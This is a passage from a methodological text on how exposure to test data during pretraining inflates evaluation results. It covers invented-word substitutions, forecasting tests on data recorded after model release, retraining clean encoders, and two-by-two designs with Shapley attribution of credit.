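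| New vectors, random starting values | 79.3 | 36.8 |
| New vectors, starting from the average of old ones | 37.9 | 7.0 |

Invented strings lower accuracy at least as much in the familiar role as in the new one. The loss therefore comes from handling an unfamiliar word, and these results give no sign that T5 did well on the original test because it had seen "hedgehog" as an object during pretraining. Familiarity with the word is still a benefit of pretraining, though a different one from knowing the answer, so the original score overstates how well T5 would do with words it has never seen. Strings of 15 letters or more did no worse than shorter ones, so length does not explain the loss.

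New vectors produce a different pattern. When they start with random values, T5 handles the new word fairly well in its familiar role but fails in the new one. Kim and colleagues wanted to remove the benefit of exposure, but that alone should not leave a pretrained network worse than one with no pretraining. On the same test, a small version of T5 scored 28% with full pretraining and 75% with none. Pretraining must have made the new vectors harder to use, perhaps because they differ from the vectors the network had learned to work with. Kim and colleagues report this harm themselves, and because of it the 51 points can't be used to estimate how much exposure had raised the original score.

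They recommend choosing a replacement that suits the question. Invented strings resemble the unfamiliar names that a deployed model will receive as input, while new vectors are relevant to someone who plans to add symbols to a model's vocabulary.

### Two later tests with invented words

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) extended the experiment with strings to SCAN and to GeoQuery, a set of questions about geography. Accuracy fell sharply for two pretrained models, T5 and BART, but not for networks trained from scratch.

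The new strings are not harder for every network, but they may be harder for pretrained ones because of tokenization. A network trained from scratch often gets its vocabulary from the benchmark, in which case "hedgehog" and "bahufowu" are both arbitrary symbols. A pretrained model has to assemble "bahufowu" from fragments. The comparison shows that pretrained models had an advantage with real words, but it does not separate knowledge of the words from ease of reading and writing them.

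The substitution also changed how the models ranked. Sun and colleagues compared rankings using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Rankings from repeated runs of the same test had an average correlation of 0.76. Between the original and modified tests, the correlation was 0.54 to 0.69 on GeoQuery, about 0.6 on COGS and less than 0.3 on SCAN. The SCAN figure is the least reliable, because several models' scores had standard deviations of more than ten points between runs.

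In *Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI*, Fu and Frank (2024) used invented words to check a conclusion about training rather than a score. Their task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "A man tries to catch his dog" does not settle whether "A man catches his pet" is true. To see this, a model has to combine a fact about a verb (trying is not succeeding) with a fact about nouns (a dog is a pet). Fu and Frank found that RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, combined such facts less well when it learned the verbs and the other relations in separate stages instead of together. They then replaced the verbs and many of the related words with pseudo-words, so that "manage" became "blicke", and repeated the experiment:

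| Training | Real words | Pseudo-words |
|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 46.2% | 39.3% |
| Verbs first | 38.0% | 36.6% |
| Verbs last | 34.6% | 33.9% |

The order of the three conditions stayed the same, and Fu and Frank conclude that pretraining data did not affect their results. Their conclusion is fair for the direction of the effect but not for its size. With pseudo-words, training in stages lowered scores by 2.7 points instead of 8.2 with verbs first, and by 5.4 instead of 11.5 with verbs last. All the scores are also low. A model that always answered "undecided" would average 56% over the nine types of combination, so the conditions had little room to differ.

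Anyone who tests with invented material should therefore also use it in a task that requires no generalization, run an untrained network, and try more than one kind of invented material. These checks matter more with a frozen encoder because it cannot adjust to the new material, whereas T5 and RoBERTa could adjust to the new words during fine-tuning. Suppose the researcher in the animal experiment tests the classifier on computer-drawn creatures that resemble no real species. If accuracy falls, the classifier may have failed to generalize, or the encoder may produce poor features for drawings. Testing on drawings of zebras in the same style would help distinguish these explanations.

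### Forecasting what has not happened yet

New recordings avoid this difficulty because they are as natural as the old ones. They are especially well suited to forecasting, where a model predicts the next measurements in a series from past ones. Recent forecasting models learn from huge collections of series and then predict new series without further training. Most public test series are older than these models, so a good score may reflect memory.

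In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested forecasters only on values dated 1 January 2026 or later. They compared four classical statistical methods, three methods trained on the test series' own history, and six pretrained models. The pretrained models were three from Amazon's Chronos family, two from Google's TimesFM family, and Salesforce's Moirai-2. The test series form seven groups from five domains, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi fixed the rules for choosing them before seeing any results.

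Their main error measure is

MASE = average error of the forecast / average error of a naive forecast on the past data

where the naive forecast repeats the last value, or the value from the same point in the previous cycle. Lower is better. The table gives the best average in each class of method:

| Group | Series | Classical | Trained on the series | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia traffic, daily | 500 | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
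| Wikipedia traffic, weekly | 500 | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia traffic, monthly | 500 | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| Electricity, hourly | 46 | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

A few extreme series can skew an average, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the thirteen forecasters on each series and picked winners by average rank. Pretrained models won five groups. The classical method Theta came first on electricity, though some pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, the test found no difference between any of the methods, including the naive forecast.

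The largest gain was on weekly Wikipedia traffic, where the best pretrained model had 28% less error than the best classical method, but only 11% less than the best method trained on the series. Even so, the pretrained models beat their strongest rival, whether classical or trained on the series, by more in each Wikipedia group than in any non-Wikipedia group.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first checked whether properties of the series themselves explained where pretraining helped. They found no support for the idea that it helps most where the data have a strong repeating cycle or less noise, though seven groups are too few to rule out such explanations. Wikipedia traffic had almost no measurable cycle at the periods they tested, while weather had the strongest cycle and a middling gain. Exchange rates were as irregular as Wikipedia traffic, but pretraining brought no gain there.

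### A model raised on Wikipedia traffic

The training data offered a better explanation. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023) lists the data behind the first TimesFM. About 374 billion of the 381 billion time points are Wikipedia page-view counts from 2012 to November 2023. Wikipedia's share of the examples used in training was lower, because Das and colleagues drew 20% of them from synthetic series and balanced the rest by time scale. But TimesFM had still learned from millions of Wikipedia series at the same daily, weekly and monthly scales as the test.

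To check whether this mattered, Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared the pretrained models with each other. All six forecast the same series, so a series that is easy for everyone favours nobody. On each series they ranked the six from best to worst and computed

rank difference = average rank of the TimesFM models − average rank of the Chronos models

The difference averaged −0.53 over the 1,500 Wikipedia series, which put TimesFM about half a place ahead. It averaged −0.09 over the 754 others, where TimesFM was almost level.

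The contrast is small, though chance is unlikely to explain it (p < 0.00001). The rank-biserial correlation, which measures how far two sets of numbers separate, was −0.13. Ignoring ties, this means that TimesFM's advantage is larger on a randomly chosen Wikipedia series than on a randomly chosen other series about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi present the result as an association, not a proven mechanism, because it rests on one domain and one well-described collection of training data. TimesFM may do well on Wikipedia traffic for other reasons. For example, it may be better at series sampled less often, since all the Wikipedia series are daily, weekly or monthly, while 725 of the 754 others are hourly. It would have been useful to also test hourly Wikipedia traffic, which was in TimesFM's training data too.

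The comparison also doesn't separate exposed models from unexposed ones. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) lists many of the datasets used to train the original Chronos, including 100,000 daily Wikipedia series. These series contain about 270 million time points, roughly 0.3% of the 84 billion that *Chronos* (2024) reports in total. Most of the rest is weather data, with about 79 billion points coming from one hourly collection, WeatherBench.

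If familiarity matters, Chronos should do relatively well on weather, and it does. In the ranking of all thirteen forecasters, the Chronos models average 0.2 places ahead of the TimesFM models on weather and trail them in the other six groups. Time scale alone can't explain the difference, because air quality is also hourly and TimesFM leads there by 0.4 places. This adds only modest support for the familiarity explanation, since the lead on weather is small and the newer Chronos models may have trained on a different mixture of data.

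Familiarity with Wikipedia explains little of the 28% gain over classical methods, though it may explain why one pretrained model beats another. Chronos-2, the newest Chronos model, had 26% less error than the best classical method on the same weekly series. On daily traffic, the best TimesFM model had 26% less error and Chronos-2 had 21% less. On monthly traffic, the two families did equally well. Heavy exposure to Wikipedia seems to add at most about five points here. Having some exposure instead of none could have a larger effect, but this test can't measure it because every pretrained model's training data may include some Wikipedia traffic.

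### Checking the release date

Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that every model they tested was published before 1 January 2026. This is wrong for TimesFM-3, which ranked first on daily and weekly Wikipedia traffic. Jain and Sen (2026) announced its release in *TimesFM-3* on 31 August 2026, eight months after the test period began.

The mistake probably did not affect the results. According to the model's documentation, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, TimesFM-3's Wikipedia data end in November 2023 and its search data in 2022. We depend on the developers' account for these dates, whereas a 2025 release date would by itself rule out training on data from 2026. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) notes that the published details of the model come from Google's own documents and files. The test also included TimesFM-2.5, which Jain and Sen date to September 2025. Its error was within 2% of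 TimesFM-3's on all three Wikipedia groups, so the main finding does not depend on the newer model.

Waiting for new data has other drawbacks. Only eight complete months of 2026 were available, so the monthly forecasts had to be shorter than the usual 18 months. Testing from a single starting date also leaves open whether the results would hold at another time of year. Once developers train models on data from 2026, the test set will no longer protect against contamination.

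### The exposure that remains

Set against the levels of exposure in the audit, the two techniques remove different things:

| Level of exposure | Invented words | Data recorded after release |
|---|---|---|
| Copies and near-copies | Removed | Removed |
| Semantic duplicates | Removed where the invented word matters to the answer | Can remain if new data repeat old patterns |
| Classes or structures | Removed for the words, but not for the grammar around them | Remains |
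| Domain | Remains | Remains |

Photographs of zebras taken next year would be new items of an old class, like most of the recently published proteins in Thorstenson's experiment. For claims about new domains, Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend holding out whole domains, not just dates. Researchers can do this only if developers disclose what their training data contain. The domains with the most public data are the easiest to test on, but they are also the most likely to be in the training data.

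## Pretraining a second encoder without the test structures

New test material always differs from the old in several ways, so a lower score may only mean that the new items are harder. A researcher can avoid this problem by keeping the old test and changing the encoder's pretraining. In the animal experiment, the researcher would delete every photograph of a test species, such as a zebra or an otter, from the pretraining data, train a second encoder on the rest, and repeat the same test. The score with the second encoder shows how well the system does when the species are new to it.

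Pretraining a second encoder without the test structures is the strongest control for exposure, because it compares the two encoders' results on each test photograph. It also takes by far the most compute and is easy to get wrong.

### How to build a clean encoder

The two encoders should differ only in whether their pretraining data included the test structures. A careful experiment has five steps:

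1. List the test structures, decide how close a relative still counts, and delete every matching item from a copy of the pretraining data.
2. From another copy, delete the same amount of randomly chosen data.
3. Pretrain an encoder on each version of the data, with the same architecture, settings and number of training steps, and repeat this from several random starting points.
4. Compare the encoders on a control set, which has nothing to do with the test and is missing from all versions of the data.
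5. Freeze the encoders and run the baseline and the method on each one, with the same labelled examples and the same search for good settings.

In step 3, it is better to fix the number of training steps than the number of passes through the data, because with fixed passes an encoder that lost 10% of its data would also get 10% less training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained encoders of the ESM-2 design with and without one group of proteins, and gave every encoder 150,000 steps, or about 315 billion tokens.

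The computing time needed for pretraining rises quickly with the size of the encoder. In *Cross-modal Representation Learning for Zero-shot Action Recognition*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2022) report that training one version of CLIP took 18 days on 592 graphics processors, which comes to 29 years on a single processor. An experiment with the original data, the clean data and three versions with random deletions would need five such runs. Controls that need less computing, such as the pretraining-aware split that Hermann and colleagues used, change the test cases instead of the encoder.

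Many researchers therefore train small encoders and assume that large ones behave the same way, which may understate the effect of exposure. Maiwald and colleagues trained encoders with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and found that removing the protein group did more harm in larger encoders, because the encoders trained on the full data improved faster with size. Removing the group hardly changed performance on other proteins at any size. This agrees with the language-model experiments above, in which larger models gained more from the same exposure.

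Another way to save money is to share one training run among several experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments while training a language model on 210 billion tokens, and together the ten changed only 1.8% of the data. Because one experiment could affect the result of another, they first continued training an existing model with the planned changes and found negligible interactions. Their experiments mostly added material rather than removing it, but a researcher could use the same approach by adding photographs of several test species to a collection that has none.

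### Removing zebras also removes data

Suppose the clean encoder scores 11 points lower than the original. Some of the drop may come from pretraining on fewer photographs or fewer kinds of animal, and would have occurred no matter which species the researcher deleted.

Deleting pretraining data can also raise downstream accuracy. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2022) showed this on several tasks by removing the ImageNet classes that had the worst influence on each one. Deletion therefore has effects besides reducing exposure, and these can raise or lower the score.

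The remedy is the random deletion in step 2. With the same method and test throughout,

effect of exposure ≈ S(random deletion) − S(test structures deleted)

effect of having less data ≈ S(all data) − S(random deletion)

If the animal classifier scores 90% with all the data, 88% after a random deletion and 79% without the test species, then 9 points of the 11-point drop come from losing exposure to those species and 2 from the smaller dataset. One random deletion is not enough, since it might remove very useful classes or harmful ones.

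The researcher also has to decide which classes to draw the random deletions from. Ten classes drawn from all of ImageNet would include a few animals along with some furniture and vehicles, so an encoder pretrained without them would learn more about animals than the clean encoder does. Deleting ten other animals is a closer match. It is the right comparison for a claim about new species, because the difference between the two encoders then shows what pretraining on the test species added, rather than pretraining on animals in general.

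Another design avoids the problem of matching. The researcher divides the test species into two halves and trains two encoders. Encoder A's data include the species in half 1 but not those in half 2, and encoder B's data include half 2 but not half 1. If A₁ is encoder A's accuracy on half 1, and so on, then

effect of exposure = ½ × [(A₁ − B₁) + (B₂ − A₂)]

If encoder A is 3 points better at everything, A₁ and A₂ rise equally and the advantage cancels out. The classifier should choose among the species of only one half at a time, because otherwise the familiar species compete with the unfamiliar ones. For a claim about unseen species, the relevant scores are B₁ and A₂. Singh used a similar design for fine-tuning.

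### Proteins in pairs

Proteins suit this kind of experiment because small protein encoders take little compute to train and homology searches can find relatives of the test proteins. Szymborski and Emad, in *A flaw in using pre-trained pLLMs in protein-protein interaction inference models*, studied the task of predicting whether two proteins interact from their sequences. Many recent systems for this task use features from a pretrained encoder.

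They trained two small encoders on Swiss-Prot. According to the Emad COMBINE Lab's *Definitions & Glossary*, which documents the code, the "strict" encoder's training data excluded the proteins in the interaction test, while the "non-strict" encoder's included them. Exposure to the test proteins measurably inflated the interaction scores but did not have the same effect on keyword annotation, in which a system assigns descriptive labels to one protein at a time.

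The encoders were trained on sequences alone, so the non-strict encoder's training data included the test proteins' sequences but not their labels. Bernhofer and Rost had argued that pretraining on unlabelled test proteins was harmless because no annotations could leak. The keyword result is compatible with their view, but the interaction result shows that their view does not hold for every task.

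The keyword result also suggests that the strict encoder was not worse merely because it trained on fewer proteins, since it would then probably have done worse on keywords too. This argument is weaker if both encoders trained on many of the keyword test proteins, because we would then expect little difference between them whether or not exposure matters for keywords. The glossary describes the strict data as excluding the proteins of the interaction test, but does not mention those of the keyword test.

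If the contrast is real, pairs may be more sensitive for several reasons. One is that a system may need good features for both proteins to judge a pair. Suppose exposure raises the share of proteins with good features from 80% to 90%, a gain of 10 points. The share of pairs in which both proteins have good features then rises from 64% to 81%, a gain of 17 points.

Pairs also offer shortcuts that single proteins do not. *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction* (Bernett, Blumenthal and List, 2024) found that when researchers split interaction data at random, models learn only from sequence similarity and from how many partners each protein has. *Protein Language Models are Accidental Taxonomists* describes how a system can do well by checking whether the two proteins come from the same species. The real pairs in these datasets almost always do,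 while researchers often make the negative examples by pairing proteins at random, which can join a human protein to one from yeast.

Exposure might make these shortcuts easier to use, because an encoder may represent a protein's family and species more precisely if it trained on that protein. This conjecture would be easy to test. If the species shortcut is responsible for the non-strict encoder's advantage, that advantage should shrink when all the pairs, real and random, come from one species.

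These results also affect how to read other work on interactions. BIONETS's *Paper published in ISMB 2025 proceedings* reports that features from ESM-2 raise accuracy on an unbiased interaction test to around 0.65 whatever architecture researchers put on top, so the improvement comes from the encoder. But ESM-2 may well have trained on many of the test proteins, and some of the improvement could be the kind of inflation that Szymborski and Emad found.

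Exposure is not the only problem in this field. Szymborski and Emad also tested systems on interactions between human and SARS-CoV-2 proteins, and on how single changes to a protein affect binding strength. Systems failed to generalize to these tasks whether or not they used a pretrained encoder.

### Why validation scores miss the overlap

The comparison of strict and non-strict encoders either includes the test proteins in the pretraining data or excludes them. *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* instead varies how much the test proteins overlap with the pretraining data. The task is to find protein domains, which are recurring parts of proteins with their own structure. The score is sensitivity, the share of true domains that the system finds.

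The study first divides a large collection of proteins into training, validation and test sets, with no detectable homology between sets. It uses the same division for pretraining and the downstream task. It then adds different amounts of test data to the pretraining set while keeping the architecture, computing budget and downstream training the same.

More overlap substantially increased sensitivity on the test set but barely changed the metrics that developers usually watch: the training loss, the encoder's perplexity on the validation proteins, and the downstream score on those proteins.

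The training loss is insensitive because it is an average over all the data. If 1% of the pretraining proteins belong to test families, and training on them lowers the loss on those families by 0.3, the average falls by only 0.003, which is easy to overlook. The validation proteins are unrelated to the test proteins, so what the encoder learns about the test families doesn't change the validation scores.

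This makes the validation set a good control. It shows that the encoders with more overlap were not better in general, so the study can attribute their higher test scores to the overlap. In experiments where the encoders do differ in general quality, a researcher can correct for the difference by subtracting the change in the control score from the change in the test score.

Most projects have no such control, because the validation and test sets usually come from the same source. If the encoder's pretraining data included that source, both scores are too high by a similar amount, so they agree and the researcher concludes that the system generalizes well. In the animal experiment, validation photographs of zebras would not reveal the problem, because pretraining would help the encoder as much on them as on the test photographs.

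The study also found that useful information about protein domains appears early in pretraining, so shortening the pretraining is unlikely to be a good defence against exposure. Short runs might still be enough to compare a clean encoder with an exposed one using little compute, but only if the effect of the overlap also appears early, which this finding does not establish.

### An encoder with 611 classes

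For photographs, the best-known clean encoder comes from research on class-incremental learning, where a system learns classes in batches. In *Open-World Continual Learning*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) wanted a pretrained encoder that had not seen the test classes. They tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the last of which takes its pictures from ImageNet. They went through the 1,000 ImageNet classes by hand, removed 389 that were identical or similar to a test class, and pretrained a vision transformer on the other 611. They then froze it and trained only the layers that rescale the features and small added layers called adapters.

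The clean encoder still helped a great deal. Averaged over five experiments, the accuracy of two methods, DER++ and PASS, rose from 46.88% and 32.42% without pretraining to 66.89% and 68.25% with the 611-class encoder. Gains of 20 and 36 points are hard to explain by exposure to the test classes, so much of the benefit of pretraining must come from elsewhere. An encoder can evidently learn about edges, textures and shapes from one set of objects and apply what it learned to another.

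The gains measure this general benefit only approximately. The pretrained runs used a particular transformer with adapters and enlarged the small test pictures to fit it, so the change of network may account for some of the difference. The encoder also kept its domain familiarity, since the 611 remaining classes contain the same kind of photograph. Comparing this encoder with no pretraining also cannot show how much the 389 missing classes would have added. To measure that, Kim and colleagues would have needed one encoder trained on all 1,000 classes and another trained after removing 389 classes unlike those in the tests.

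The encoder is useful mainly because it allows a fair test of methods on classes it was not trained on. Kim and colleagues' method, MORE, averaged 71.59% with this encoder, 3.3 points more than PASS. This is evidence for the strictest of the three claims at the start, that a method works on things that are new to both the method and its encoder.

Pretraining also changed the ranking of the methods, even when the pretraining data excluded the test classes. Without pretraining, BiC had the highest average of the thirteen older methods, at 47.7%. With the pretrained encoder, it gained only 8 points and fell to tenth, while HAL rose from 13.7% to 65.39% and came fourth. A change in ranking between two encoders therefore doesn't by itself show that one of them was exposed to the test classes.

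A newer method shows why the clean encoder may have to come with clean data. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MISA, which, like L2P, steers a frozen encoder with learned prompts. MISA trains these prompts on the encoder's pretraining data before the downstream task begins. Kang and colleagues report that MISA beats recent competitors by up to 18.39% on CIFAR-100 and 22.06% on Tiny-ImageNet.

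With MISA, the prompts can add a second source of exposure, so subtracting the baseline no longer cancels it. For the test classes to be new to MISA, we would therefore need both the 611-class encoder and prompt data that excludes the 389 classes.

### When only the baseline needs the exposure

A clean encoder can also make a method look better against its baseline. *One-Shot Learning for Semantic Segmentation* (2017) studied systems that receive one labelled picture of a new kind of object and must mark the pixels of such objects in another picture. The test classes came from the PASCAL dataset. The study used two versions of the AlexNet encoder, one trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other on the 771 that do not overlap with any PASCAL class.

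The baseline, a logistic regression on the encoder's features, did worse with the clean encoder. The proposed method still did well, and beat the 28.1% scored by the best baseline built on VGG, a larger network. According to the study, the baseline could not learn good features without pretraining labels for the test classes, and the method's own training made up for the missing labels.

As in Kravets and colleagues' experiments, exposure had made the method's advantage look smaller than it was. However, the 771 classes exclude every PASCAL class, including those the method is allowed to train on. The study gives this as a possible reason for an initial gap between the two encoders. Removing only the test classes would better isolate the effect of exposure to the test.

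### Actions in videos

Removing test classes from pretraining causes the clearest drop in performance in video recognition. In zero-shot action recognition, a system trains on some actions, such as playing basketball, and then has to recognize others from their labels alone. Lin and colleagues point out that the encoders in this field had often trained on the supposedly unseen actions. C3D, for example, was trained on a collection of sports videos with 23 classes identical to those in UCF101, a standard test.

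Their own system, ResT, has no separately pretrained encoder. They trained all of it from scratch on Kinetics, a dataset of 545,317 videos in 700 classes, after removing the classes whose names were too close to a test class. They also trained it without removing any classes. The table shows accuracy on UCF101 for their largest version:

| Training classes | Selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 605 | Without classes close to UCF101, HMDB51 or ActivityNet | 55.9% |
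| 664 | Without classes close to UCF101 or HMDB51 | 58.7% |
| 400 | Older, smaller version of Kinetics, nothing removed | 61.1% |
| 700 | Nothing removed | 69.2% |

Keeping the 36 overlapping classes raised accuracy by 10.5 points. The systems with 664 and 700 classes also differ in the amount and variety of their training data, so adding any 36 classes might have produced some of that gain.

The first row of the table gives a rough idea of how much of the drop comes from having fewer classes. To test on a third dataset, ActivityNet, Lin and colleagues removed 59 more classes, which they had not considered too close to UCF101. This lowered the UCF101 score by 2.8 points. At the same rate, removing 36 classes would lower it by about 1.7 points, which leaves almost 9 of the 10.5 points for the overlap. The 59 classes were not chosen at random, and both datasets contain many sports, so removing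 random classes might have lowered the score even less.

The version with 400 classes supports the same conclusion. It had 264 fewer classes than the clean version but scored 2.4 points higher. This difference is less certain, because the clean version's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across ten random selections of test classes.

Overlap matters so much here because ResT recognizes an unseen action by averaging the features of training actions with related names, weighted by how related the names are. For example, it represents "clap" as a mixture of shouting, singing, saluting and dancing the macarena. If the training data already contain an action with the same name, that action can supply the features directly, and the test becomes ordinary classification for that class. A method that depends less on class names might gain less from the same overlap.

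Overlap does not guarantee a high score, either. When Lin and colleagues gave ResT frozen features from C3D, a contaminated encoder, accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 58.7% for the clean version trained from scratch. The networks differ in design, so the gap does not measure the effect of exposure.

### English encoders that trained on other languages

Sometimes the test structures are too hard to remove, so nobody can produce a clean encoder. Several studies had found that language models trained "only on English" did surprisingly well in other languages, and took this as a sign that the models had learned something general about language. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, checked whether the training data were all English.

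Blevins and Zettlemoyer ran a language identification program on six standard English collections and found between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages in each. The shares are small, about 0.78% of the data for the model RoBERTa and 0.22% for T5, but the collections are so large that this is still a lot of text. The counts are estimates because the program flags some English lines by mistake. When they examined 200 flagged lines from each collection, 55 were entirely English in one collection and only 3 in another.

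Blevins and Zettlemoyer then trained probes on frozen features to identify parts of speech in about fifty languages, and compared the accuracy for each language with the amount of that language in the pretraining data. The rank correlation was 0.59 and 0.67 for the two sizes of RoBERTa, where 1 means identical rankings, but about 0.3 for BERT and only 0.13 for T5. The correlations for BERT and T5 are probably low partly because these models replace many characters from non-Latin scripts with a placeholder, which makes the text harder to learn from. When they accounted for languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, the correlation for T5 rose to 0.31.

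Exposure is therefore a good explanation for much of RoBERTa's success in other languages, but a correlation cannot prove it. Languages that are common on English websites may also be easier for an English model because they share an alphabet and many words with English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer also checked grammatical similarity to English, which was less closely related to RoBERTa's accuracy than the amount of text was, but they did not test both factors together.

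They acknowledge that the obvious next step is to retrain the models on text that is certainly English. They doubt that this is possible, because programs make mistakes and there is far too much text for people to check. T5's data had already been filtered for English. Removing zebras from a large web collection would raise the same problem, because many photographs of them have captions that don't mention the animal.

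A researcher who cannot remove all the exposure can still vary it. An encoder trained with 90% of the foreign text removed would still have seen some of it, but if exposure matters, it should do worse in those languages than one trained on the full data. Removing the same amount of English text instead would again show how much of the loss comes from having less data.

Researchers can also look for such a relationship within a single model, as Blevins and Zettlemoyer did. *Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* did this for its extra training of protein encoders. The extra training improved predictions of what proteins do, but predictions of a function did not improve more when the protein part associated with it was more common in the extra training data. This is some evidence against exposure as the cause of the improvement, though a weak relationship could be hard to detect, and the check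 does not cover the encoder's original pretraining.

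## Dividing the credit between encoder and method

A clean encoder shows how well a system does without exposure, and the encoder-only baseline shows how well it does without the method. A researcher who has both can run all four combinations, which statisticians call a two-by-two design. All the accuracies in this example are invented:

| Invented example 1 | Baseline | New classifier | Method gain |
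|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed encoder | 80% | 84% | 4 points |
| Clean encoder | 60% | 72% | 12 points |
| Exposure effect | 20 points | 12 points | |

Suppose the two encoders trained on equal amounts of data and differ only in whether those data included the test species. The classifier then gains 4 points on the exposed encoder and 12 on the clean one. Exposure adds 20 points to the baseline's accuracy but only 12 to the classifier's. The difference between the two gains is the interaction:

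interaction = (84 − 80) − (72 − 60) = −8

Subtracting the exposure effects gives the same number, 12 − 20 = −8. A negative interaction means the method and the exposure partly substitute for each other. For example, both may make it easier to tell a zebra from a horse, so having both helps less than the sum of their separate effects.

### Why the order matters

Suppose a paper compares the new classifier on the exposed encoder with the baseline on the clean one. The total difference is 84 − 60 = 24 points. If we change the encoder first, accuracy goes from 60 to 80 to 84, so the encoder gets 20 points of credit and the method gets 4. If we change the method first, accuracy goes from 60 to 72 to 84, so each gets 12. Both splits add up to 24, and the data give no reason to prefer either order. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which is about banks' forecasts,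 describes the same problem for any number of inputs. Every order gives a split that adds up exactly to the total, but the splits differ.

The usual remedy is to average over all the orders. Economists call the result the Shapley value:

encoder's share = ½ × (20 + 12) = 16

method's share = ½ × (4 + 12) = 8

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses Shapley values to divide improvements in image recognition among better algorithms, more computing power and more data. For most pairs of models it compares, algorithms get between 25% and 70% of the credit. With three factors, the calculation averages each factor's contribution over the six orders in which they could be added, and it needs a measured or estimated score for each of the eight combinations of factors.

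Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of order, but it splits the interaction equally between the encoder and the method. This equal split is a convention, and it can hide the most important result.

### A gain that needs the exposure

Here is a second invented example:

| Invented example 2 | Baseline | New classifier | Method gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed encoder | 70% | 82% | 12 points |
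| Clean encoder | 60% | 61% | 1 point |
| Exposure effect | 10 points | 21 points | |

The interaction is now +11. The order-averaged split assigns 15.5 of the 22-point total difference to the encoder and 6.5 to the method. The method's share is 30%, almost the same as the 33% in example 1, although the two tables support opposite conclusions about unseen species.

In example 1, the 12-point gain on the clean encoder is evidence that the classifier helps with species that are new to the whole system. A researcher with only the exposed encoder would have underestimated this gain. In example 2, the classifier beats the baseline by 12 points with the exposed encoder on these species, which may be all that park staff need. But this doesn't show that the classifier transfers to unseen species, because almost all of the gain disappears without the exposure. The classifier probably makes better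 use of what the encoder learned about these species in pretraining.

If the gains had been equal, testing the method on the exposed encoder alone would have led to the right conclusion about the method. Nobody can know in advance whether the gains will be equal, so testing on a clean encoder as well is worth the extra work.

### A real two-by-two with language models

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, ran a two-by-two experiment of this kind, with a language model in place of the encoder and further training in place of the method. They continued pretraining two copies of each of four Qwen2.5 and Gemma3 models on 25 billion tokens. For one copy, the first 2 billion tokens included the test sets of GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (programming), each repeated five times. The other copy trained on the same mixture without the test sets.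 They then trained both copies on the tasks' ordinary training sets, using either worked solutions or GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in the experiments with random rewards.

Before this last step, the contaminated and clean models scored about the same. Afterwards, the contaminated models were more than 2 points ahead in every comparison but one. The training helped the contaminated models more, which is a positive interaction, as in example 2. A researcher who checked for an exposure effect only before the last step would have found none.

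Kocyigit and Yildirim also compared the models on GSMPlus, whose questions had not been copied into the added data. The contaminated models had almost no advantage there after training on worked solutions, but a small one after GRPO. They suggest that GRPO turns leaked material into skills that generalize. This is possible, but GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so the models had trained on close variants of its questions. The advantage could be the shallow generalization that Spiesberger and colleagues found with semantic duplicates.

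The "clean" label also applies only to the 25 billion added tokens. If the original developers had already trained the models on GSM8K, the experiment measures the effect of additional exposure.

### An advantage that strong pretraining hid

When a method shows only a small gain on a strong encoder, readers may wrongly credit the encoder with what the method did. *When Prompt-based Incremental Learning Does Not Meet Strong Pretraining* (Tang, Peng and Zheng, 2023) provides an example from class-incremental learning. Its method, APG, steers a frozen encoder with prompts, as L2P does. L2P and a related method, DualPrompt, choose prompts from a stored pool by comparing the encoder's features, so they depend on those features being good. APG instead trains a small network to generate the prompts.

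Tang and colleagues report that APG's lead over DualPrompt was 1.03% with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet-21k, 8.37% with one pretrained on the much smaller Tiny-ImageNet, and 39.54% without pretraining. This looks like strong evidence that good pretraining had hidden the method's value, but the three numbers don't all come from the same test. The first two are for CIFAR-100 in 20 batches. The third matches their results for ImageNet-Subset, a different dataset, in 14 batches after the first (69.87% against 30.33%). The closest results for CIFAR-100 are these:

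| Encoder | DualPrompt | APG | APG's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 87.61% | 88.64% | 1.03 points |
| Pretrained on Tiny-ImageNet | 79.13% | 87.50% | 8.37 points |
| Trained only on the first 40 classes | 11.86% | 62.41% | 50.55 points |

Even the 50-point lead is not comparable with the other two. "Without pretraining" means the encoder was much smaller and was trained on the first batch of classes, then frozen. DualPrompt was designed for strong encoders, and Tang and colleagues note that it learned little after the first batch. APG led SSRE, a method that does not need a pretrained encoder, by only 0.7 points in the same setting and by 7.8 points on ImageNet-Subset in ten batches.

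These leads are measured against DualPrompt, a rival method, rather than an encoder-only baseline, so they are not method gains as defined here. The only simple baseline in the comparison retrains the whole encoder on one batch after another, and averages 17.63% with the ImageNet-21k weights. Nearest class mean would have been a far better baseline.

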